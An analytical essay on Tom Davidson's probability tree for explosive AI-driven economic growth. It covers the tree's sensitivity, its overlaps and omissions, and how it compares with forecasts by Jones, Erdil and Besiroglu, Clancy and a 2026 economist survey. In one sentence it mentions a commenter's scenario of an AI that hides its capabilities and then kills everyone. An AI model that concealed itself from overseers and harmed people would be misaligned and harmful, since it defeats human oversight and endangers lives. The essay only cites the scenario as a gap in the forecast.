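The chance that capable AI arrives has the largest effect on the total probability. Raising that chance by ten percentage points adds almost six points to the total, while lowering the chance of a bottleneck by ten points adds fewer than four. Later evidence has also changed the AI estimate the most, because forecasters now expect capable AI much sooner than they did in 2021.

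But a higher chance of arrival can't raise the total much above 60%, because Davidson gave only a 60% chance of explosive growth once such AI exists. A higher chance of arrival also makes the other disagreements more important. Raising the chance of a bottleneck from 25% to 50% lowers the total by nine percentage points if the chance of arrival is 45%, and by eighteen if it is 90%.

A 90% chance of arrival would also lower the probability of sub-exponential growth, the most likely outcome in the original tree, from about 40% to 15%, and that of exponential growth from 25% to 16%. It would double the chance of growth settling between 5% and 30%, to about 14%.

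### Where the objections entered the calculation

Davidson discussed many objections, but most of them do not have a number of their own:

| Reason for doubt | Where it affects the calculation |
|---|---|
| Capable AI may not arrive in time | Its own number, 55% |
| Regulation, scarce materials, slow experiments and other bottlenecks | Their own number, 25% in total |
| Research gets harder as technology improves | Inside the 80%, because the growth models already include it |
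| Nobody has confirmed the growth models | Inside the 80% |
| Some tasks may stay human | Mostly in the chance of arrival, because AI robots do every job by definition |
| Technology may reach physical limits | Inside the 25% |
| Economic data show no acceleration | Timing only: it lowers the chance before 2040 |
| Growth of 30% has never happened, and some models predict infinite output | Nowhere |
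| Economists expect growth of about 2% a year | Nowhere |

The study's appendix on objections includes the claim that the growth models are unconfirmed, which Davidson called partially convincing. One version is that if more people and output lead to more ideas, larger countries should grow faster than smaller ones, and they don't. Davidson replied by citing Charles Jones's remark that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. Countries borrow one another's ideas, so comparing them can't test the theory.

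That reply answers the objection but also makes the models harder to confirm, because a proper test needs economies that cannot share ideas. Kremer compared regions that were cut off from one another, but he had only five, which is a small sample.

The tree also shows that the economic objections contributed little to Davidson's doubts. He gave about a 72% chance that growth would not explode. About 54 percentage points of that come from the possibility that capable AI doesn't arrive in time, nine from the possibility that such AI would not tend to cause explosive growth, and another nine from bottlenecks.

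About three quarters of his doubt was therefore about AI, a subject on which he did little new research for the study. Only about a quarter was about economics, which took up most of the study, though that share would be larger if the difficulty of automating the last human tasks also lowered his estimate for AI's arrival. Someone who started with his numbers and became certain that capable AI would arrive in time would raise their probability of explosive growth to 60%, without changing their mind about any economic question.

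### What the tree counts twice

Davidson's cut from 90% to 80% allowed for the chance that the growth models fail in a fully automated economy, and his 25% covers bottlenecks that the models leave out. These two reductions overlap, because leaving out an important bottleneck is one of the main ways a model could fail. The overlap has little effect, since removing the first reduction would only raise the total from 28% to 31%.

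The estimate may also count delay twice, because the 2080 deadline already leaves twenty years for the build-up and the list of bottlenecks includes delays while people adjust to new technology. If a virtual worker arrived in 2085 and explosive growth began ten years later, this would fall under the cases where AI didn't arrive by 2080, even though Davidson expected explosive growth to follow within years.

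A third overlap could be larger. The 45% relies mainly on Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, and her definition of transformative AI already includes the effect on growth. Taken literally, her definition means Davidson should not have multiplied her forecast by 60% to allow for AI that doesn't have that effect. If he had applied the 60% only to his other two sources, the total would have been about 41%.

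Most of this reduction was probably justified. Cotra's framework is about affordable computation and doesn't examine whether mines, laboratories and governments could keep up afterwards. Davidson's doubt about AI without good robots helped to lower Cotra's figure. That doubt reduces the total only through the chance of arrival, because the 80% assumes robots that can do every job.

### What the tree leaves out

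Other simplifications make the total too high. The first estimate is about a virtual worker, but the second is about AI robots. Davidson thought the virtual worker would "probably" lead quickly to good enough robots, but this counts as certain in the tree. If the chance were 80%, the total would fall to 23%. He also accepted that AI weaker than a virtual worker might be enough, which would raise the total.

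In the tree, Davidson also gave no weight to the surveyed economists who expected growth to average about 2% a year. If he had given their view a quarter of the weight, and they saw almost no chance of explosive growth, the total probability would have been about 21%. He had reasons to doubt their forecasts, but people who disagree with most specialists usually give the specialists some weight.

Davidson's tree also has no branch for the collapse of civilisation, so the probabilities are best read as assuming that it won't happen. A 10% chance of a collapse that ruled out explosive growth would lower the total to about 25%. AI might cause such a disaster without first causing an economic boom. One LessWrong commenter described an AI system that stays hidden, makes no economically significant use of computing power and then kills everyone. In the tree, this scenario could only count as a bottleneck,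 a label that fits it poorly.

Making all three changes at once would reduce the total to about 15%, the bottom of his range.

The tree also gives too little probability to growth between 5% and 30%. The only path to this outcome is a bottleneck stopping AI that would otherwise have caused an explosion. AI that automated most work but fell short of a virtual worker could also raise growth that far. In the model based on Hanson's work, automating 80% of human work raises growth to 12% a year. The tree counts such AI as not having arrived, and it assigns all ten percentage points for weaker AI that raises growth to the range between 1.5% and 5%.

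Davidson noted that in a cautious growth model, replacing human labour could raise growth significantly without taking it above 30%. Yet if AI arrives and has no tendency to cause explosive growth, the tree includes only steady or slowing growth. Suppose growth exceeded 5% for more than twenty years in half of those cases, and in a tenth of the cases where AI doesn't arrive. The chance of a significant increase would then rise from about 7% to 17%, while the chance of explosive growth would stay the same.

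### Why the steps depend on one another

Davidson got 60% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps after arrival, which is hard to reconcile with his direct judgement of about 75%. To reach 75% while keeping the 25% chance of a bottleneck, he would have to be certain that AI robots would tend towards explosive growth. He could also reach it by changing both numbers by about nine percentage points, which would raise the chance of that tendency to 89% and lower the chance of a bottleneck to 16%.

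Part of the gap may come from an easy mistake in multiplying probabilities, which is to estimate a later step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. That assumption can change what one believes about the world.

Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, AI turns out to be good at solving hard problems, so capable AI has a 70% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a 75% chance of causing explosive growth. In the second, AI turns out to be worse at solving them, and the two chances are 20% and 45%. The averages are 45% and 60%, the same as in Davidson's tree, and multiplying them gives 27%.

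The correct answer is 31%, because when AI arrives, it is usually in the world where it is good at solving problems. The chance of explosive growth once AI has arrived is therefore 68%, not 60%. Davidson based the 80% mostly on growth theories and the 25% on a list of possible limits. Neither calculation accounts for what people would have learned about AI by the time it could do everyone's job. If he judged the probability directly, he might take this into account without noticing.

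Forecasters call a more general version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People divide an event into many steps, give each one a cautious probability and end up with a combined probability that is too low. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. They may also overlook other ways the event could happen. In *Reviews of Is Power Seeking AI an Existential Risk*, which discusses another Open Philanthropy report that used this method, one reviewer's actual view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of their own six estimates, partly because of this fallacy. Another participant thought that none of the steps seemed silly but that splitting up the question hadn't helped.

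The problem is less serious in Davidson's tree, because its main path has only three steps and he included a second path to explosive growth. Judging the whole question at once can also err in the other direction, since a vivid story about billions of AI workers makes it easy to forget that growth depends on mines and building permits. Other people's direct judgements don't settle the matter. Two debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gave 65% and 10–20% for similar questions, a much wider gap than between Davidson's 60% and 75%.

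### What happens to rough guesses when one multiplies them

A calculation can make rough guesses look more reliable than they are. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both Davidson's study and Erdil and Besiroglu's later paper useful thought experiments with limited methods. Davidson would probably accept much of that criticism of his tree, since he did not claim its specific numbers were robust.

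One can estimate how much the errors matter by giving each input a plausible range:

- 33% to 76.5% for the arrival of AI, using the lowest and highest figures from his sources
- 60% to 90% for the tendency to cause explosive growth
- 10% to 50% for the chance of a bottleneck

Choosing the least favourable value every time gives a combined probability of 11%, and choosing the most favourable gives 62%. This range is close to the 15% to 60% Davidson gave by intuition. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 16% to 49%. But the errors are probably related, because someone who overestimates how quickly AI will improve is also likely to overestimate how well it will remove obstacles.

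The tree is still useful despite such wide ranges because it shows which disagreements are worth resolving. With Davidson's other inputs held fixed, the range for AI's arrival moves the total from 21% to 46%, while the range for bottlenecks moves it only from 19% to 34%. In 2021, the best way to improve the forecast was therefore to learn more about when AI would arrive. If the chance of arrival is now close to 90%, the range for bottlenecks moves the total from 36% to 65%, and the bottleneck estimate, which Davidson had researched less than the others, matters most.

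## How other forecasters weighed the same objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's study, refused to give a probability, but he wrote that Davidson considered 30% growth by 2100 "substantially likelier than my intuitions would suggest". He called such growth "very unlikely". He praised Davidson for setting out opposing views fairly, but thought the main objections, especially the ones about bottlenecks, deserved more weight than Davidson gave them.

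Davidson and Jones also drew different lessons from history. Davidson treated past tenfold rises in growth as a reason to take another one seriously. Jones replied that the size of those rises depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero, but always about three percentage points. Measured in percentage points, no past rise resembles a jump from 3% to 30%.

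Davidson repeated his point that such reasoning would once have ruled out 3% growth too, but he accepted that the criticism made him less inclined to rely on past ratios. This hardly affects his 30% probability, because he barely used those ratios to calculate it.

Jones and Davidson also had different lengths of time in mind. Jones calculated that a century of 30% growth would make people about 250 billion times richer, which he considered practically infinite output. He found a limited period of such growth, "like a decade", more plausible. Davidson's appendix requires only slightly more than a decade, so Jones's "very unlikely" was partly a judgement on a much stronger claim than Davidson's.

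They never settled how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated a gain of 50%, and Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. If all tasks start out equally important and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

2^(σ / (1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson chose 2/3, which gives 4, while Jones's result implies a value of about 0.37. At 30% a year, the economy would use up Jones's gain in about eighteen months and Davidson's in just over five years. On either figure, AI would have to take over more tasks to keep growth above 30% for a decade.

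In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek called any answers to Davidson's question necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain. He thought the study's most important contribution might be to make readers think about the question explicitly. Davidson later added a note to this review saying he had since changed the study substantially, often because of the feedback. The reviews are therefore better evidence of how economists weighed the objections than of what they thought of the final 30% probability.

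Korinek and Philip Trammell reviewed growth models and worked out the conditions under which AI would transform the economy, but deliberately gave no probabilities. This avoids false precision, but a grant-maker deciding how much to spend on AI still needs to know how likely those conditions are.

### Nine objections on one scale

In their 2023 review for Epoch AI, which they revised in July 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how likely each of nine objections was to be decisive, assuming that AI can replace people in most or all work. They used a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

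| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world |
| Land, energy and equipment grow too slowly | 10–33% | Land and energy leave room for about a hundredfold rise in output |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | Even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years |
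| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past revisions to GDP figures show little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could raise output without new research |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% | Such services probably make up too little of the economy |
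| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace human labour in general |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is still far from them |

They compared AI regulation to nuclear arms control rather than to nuclear power regulation. Governments have strong military and economic reasons to want advanced AI, as they do with nuclear weapons, so they would probably cooperate only imperfectly. Training AI also keeps getting cheaper. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost falls by about 60% a year, which would make a given system about 10,000 times cheaper to train after a decade.

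The objection about unreliable AI does not appear by name in Davidson's list of bottlenecks. If companies cannot trust AI systems to do what they want, they may not use them, even where the law allows it. They might also keep people in charge of important decisions, and the speed of those people would then limit the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this could block explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to humans and the elasticity between tasks was only about one third.

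Essential tasks have no grade of their own in the table, because they matter to several of the objections. When AI becomes extremely productive at everything else and the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, output in Epoch's model rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1 / (1−σ))

where f is the share of tasks that stay human. For services that people want from other people, Erdil and Besiroglu considered a share of 5–10% and an elasticity of 0.7 realistic. These values allow output to rise at least two-thousandfold. In their pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks staying human and an elasticity of one third, output rises only eightfold. They considered this enough for explosive growth if it happened within a decade, but it falls short of the almost fourteenfold rise that Davidson's ten-year condition requires.

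Their answer to the objection about slow automation is less secure than its grade suggests. They imagined full automation raising output 10,000-fold. Spread evenly, that gain would mean annual growth of 12% over 80 years, 26% over 40 years, or 36% over 30 years, so the slowest transition they considered plausible is close to the 30% threshold. They also argued that growth would be uneven, with much of the gain coming near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. That makes growth above 30% more likely in at least one year, but not necessarily in ten.

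Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if such AI arrived, which on their scale means 33–66%. They did not calculate this from their grades for the nine objections. If the objections were independent, and each had a 20% chance of blocking growth if graded "unlikely" and a 5% chance if graded "very unlikely", there would be a 27% chance that none of them blocked it. That result would range from 57%, using the lowest chance of blocking growth within each grade, to 9%, using the highest.

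They had good reason to go above 27%, because the objections probably share causes. But they did not specify how strongly the objections are related, and allowing for that relationship changes the result almost as much as all the detailed grades do. Their final figure is informed by the grades, but it is a judgement about the whole question, much like Davidson's direct estimate of 75%.

### Whether Davidson's 30% assumed advanced AI

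Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at 30% overall and 60% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly described the 30% as the conditional figure, which makes them look more optimistic than Davidson, at about 50% against 30%. His actual conditional figure of 60% is near the top of their range.

Epoch's definition of explosive growth was also easier to meet. It required GWP in a single year to be 30% above its previous peak, while Davidson's appendix required growth above 30% for more than ten years. Someone with the same views about the economy should therefore have given a higher probability under Epoch's definition.

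Epoch's own figure is ambiguous too. In the introduction, Epoch puts the overall odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. In the conclusion, it gives roughly the same odds on the assumption that AI capable of this automation arrives. Both can be true only if that AI is close to certain to arrive. Epoch says in a footnote that it finds the overall view plausible but does not argue for it in the paper, so the conditional reading is safer.

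The two researchers may have become more confident since. When they appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host described them as "convinced" that explosive growth would come, although they did not expect a sudden explosion in AI's intelligence. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the host had invested in it. The host's description can't be converted into a probability.

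### Many small obstacles

Besiroglu gave a more precise number in June 2023, when he debated Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, in the magazine Asterisk. They discussed whether, once AI could perform most or all human tasks, growth would reach at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

For income per person, this threshold is about 20% a year. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by about 6, compared with almost 14 at Davidson's 30%, so this threshold is considerably easier to reach. In his own introduction to the debate, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy described faster growth from advanced AI as "pretty likely" but growth of 20% or more as "pretty unlikely".

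Clancy explained a century of steady growth with a version of the essential-task model in which the tasks are those needed to invent new technology. If every year each task takes 1% more hours and people automate 1% of the tasks, the freed workers can supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation speeds up a great deal or reaches every task.

Besiroglu agreed and expected both. He argued that earlier inventions automated small parts of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Developers could also improve AI by adding computing power, which they can expand much faster than the supply of engineers. Clancy replied that an enormous increase in the computing power devoted to AI over the previous decade had not yet raised economic growth.

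They disagreed most about how obstacles add up. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as a shortage of robots or training data in some industries and licences, scarce materials or slow experiments in others. He did not think any one of them could prevent explosive growth. Industries without such obstacles might advance very fast but shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. More of the economy would then consist of work that AI could not easily speed up.

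Some of that work would add little to output even if AI did it very well. Clancy gave the example of rival advertisers who each use more AI to win the other's customers. Political campaigns and companies fighting over patents could also use a lot of AI in this way.

Besiroglu asked for more specific evidence. He argued that a resource can hold growth back only if it is vital, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that people could not increase its supply about tenfold. This is a sensible test for a single material, but it doesn't answer Clancy, whose forecast could be right even if no single obstacle passes it. Epoch's table doesn't answer Clancy either, because he could accept that each objection is unlikely to be decisive and still expect all of them together to keep growth below 20%.

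Clancy also objected that several replies assume what they are meant to show. For example, governments will have a strong incentive to remove restrictions if AI is enormously valuable, but if it turns out less useful, the incentive is weaker and the restrictions stay. Erdil and Besiroglu also recognised that the obstacles are linked, but they were more hopeful because powerful AI might remove many at once. The link makes it more likely that most of the obstacles fall or that most remain. Whether this favours Besiroglu or Clancy depends on how good AI is at solving practical problems, which neither could measure in 2023.

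Clancy also distrusted the forecast because economists who predict explosive growth apply their models far outside the conditions the models were built for. He argued that if people can reliably reason that far ahead, then machines with much more reasoning ability should be very powerful, but if people can't, there is less reason to trust the forecast or to expect such machines to be powerful. The argument is clever but not decisive, since an AI system doesn't need to predict the distant future to run a factory or design a better chip.

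Besiroglu's own estimate was 65%, but he ended the debate by suggesting that a reasonable estimate would be between 25% and 75%. Clancy's entire range is below 25%, and Epoch similarly calls anything under 20% "unreasonably low" in its review.

### What economists expected in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares many of these forecasts, including 2023 estimates of 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

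Such numbers are hard to compare because the forecasters have different kinds of AI in mind. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by describing the AI before asking for forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate prediction records, and 401 members of the public. Participants took about eight hours on average.

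Economists considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human. Such an AI would be at least close to Davidson's virtual worker, and the scenario also includes much of the robotics that he assumed would follow. The economists gave it an average probability of 14%.

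Participants then forecast American GDP growth, averaged over five years. The medians for 2045–2049 were:

| Group | Growth on their actual expectations about AI | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Level that growth has a 10% chance of exceeding if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
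| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Nobody asked these participants for the probability of 30% growth, but the last column sets an upper limit on what most of them could have answered. A typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7%, so their chance of 30% growth in those years must have been lower.

This is better evidence about economists' views than the 2018 survey that Davidson discussed, whose participants received no information about AI. The new participants had to imagine very capable AI and still expected growth rates close to those of the American postwar boom.

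The survey covers the United States and stops at 2049, so it can't directly test a forecast for the world up to 2100. For example, an economist could expect AI to spread slowly and growth to explode in the 2070s, which the survey wouldn't capture. But the different dates and regions explain only a small part of the gap. Davidson allowed twenty years between the arrival of a virtual worker and 30% growth, and thought even this was cautious. The years 2045–2049 come 15 to 19 years after the scenario's deadline, so on his account there should already be a substantial chance of very fast growth.

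In their written reasons, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, also lists shortages of energy and chips, long construction times, ageing populations and trade wars in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Davidson had graded that objection "unconvincing" and left it out of his calculation.

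These answers are not conclusive. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The forms prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. Some participants also assumed that robots would improve more slowly than the rapid scenario specified, which would lead them to expect less growth.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Cunningham had concluded from published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this and found the opposite among their participants. They divided the variation in growth forecasts according to whether it came from differences between AI scenarios or from uncertainty within a scenario. They also separated each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement with other forecasters. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the shares were:

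| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between AI scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Variation within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Economists disagreed roughly fifty times as much over the effects of a given level of AI as over which level would arrive. But most of the variation came from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement between them.

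The result depends partly on how little growth these economists expected from rapid progress. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, and both expect 2% growth without it. If advanced AI would raise growth to 3.5%, their probability-weighted forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%, so their disagreement about AI makes little difference to their growth forecasts. If it would raise growth to 30%, their forecasts are 4.8% and 16%. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore be correct among people who accept Davidson's growth models.

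Davidson's own doubt was mostly about whether capable AI would arrive, which he gave a 45% chance, close to even odds. He disagreed with the surveyed economists mainly about what would happen afterwards. This is consistent with the survey, because the question a person is most unsure about can differ from the one on which they most disagree with others.

### Putting the forecasts on the same scale

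| Forecaster | Assumes advanced AI? | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | No | World output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100 | 30% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Yes | The same | 60% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Yes | World output rises 30% above its previous peak in one year, this century | 33–66% |
| Besiroglu in Asterisk, 2023 | Yes | Growth is ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade | 65% |
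| Clancy in Asterisk, 2023 | Yes | The same | 10–20% |
| Median economist in Karger and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, by 2030 | American growth exceeds 7% a year on average in 2045–2049 | 10% |

Most of the apparent difference between Davidson and Besiroglu comes from their definitions. If Davidson had used the debate's 20% growth threshold, his conditional estimate would have been between 60% and 76%, a range that includes Besiroglu's 65%. The range is 16 points wide because Davidson gave a 16% chance to a bottleneck that holds growth between 5% and 30%. Besiroglu was more confident that AI would arrive this century, giving it about an 80% chance, which puts his overall probability at about 52%.

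Davidson's and Clancy's estimates remain far apart whichever definition is used. If Clancy had accepted Davidson's 80% chance that AI would tend to cause explosive growth, he would have needed a 75–88% chance of a bottleneck to reach his own estimate. Davidson put that chance at 25%. Clancy also distrusted the growth models, so he may have rejected the 80%. Even with 50% in place of 80%, he would have needed a 60–80% chance of a bottleneck.

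These forecasters were connected through Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's study, employed Clancy, and paid for Epoch's review and the 2026 survey. Their answers still range from below 10% to 65%, so the shared funding does not seem to have made them agree.

### Later work on speed and bottlenecks

Some newer work addresses the bottlenecks that Davidson had little time to study. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used figures on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In the Forethought podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he discussed a result in which the economy doubles roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He did not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

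An economy that doubles every year grows by 100%, so obstacles could remove two thirds of that growth and still leave it above Davidson's threshold. This estimate weakens the objection about materials more than anything in the 2021 study does, but it is still an estimate of how fast growth could be. A reader who reposted Fin Moorhouse's July 2026 interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

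In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) similarly reported that growth in Epoch's model of AI automation surges more easily than they had expected, but they recommended only moderate optimism. A model can show that a given degree of automation is enough for 30% growth without settling whether people will reach it in time.

Davidson's later work was mainly about the speed of AI progress. In 2023 he published a study of how quickly AI might go from doing some human tasks to nearly all of them. Besiroglu cited it in arguing against Clancy, as evidence that automation would probably happen within a fairly short period around the middle of the century, not over a hundred years.

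This work and the forecast he later gave 80,000 Hours both support a higher chance of arrival than his original 45%, and a fast transition also weakens the objection about slow automation. Neither has much bearing on mines, clinical trials or governments, so they give no clear reason to change his 25% for bottlenecks.

Such changes have so far had little effect on the economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel in February 2026. That panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.
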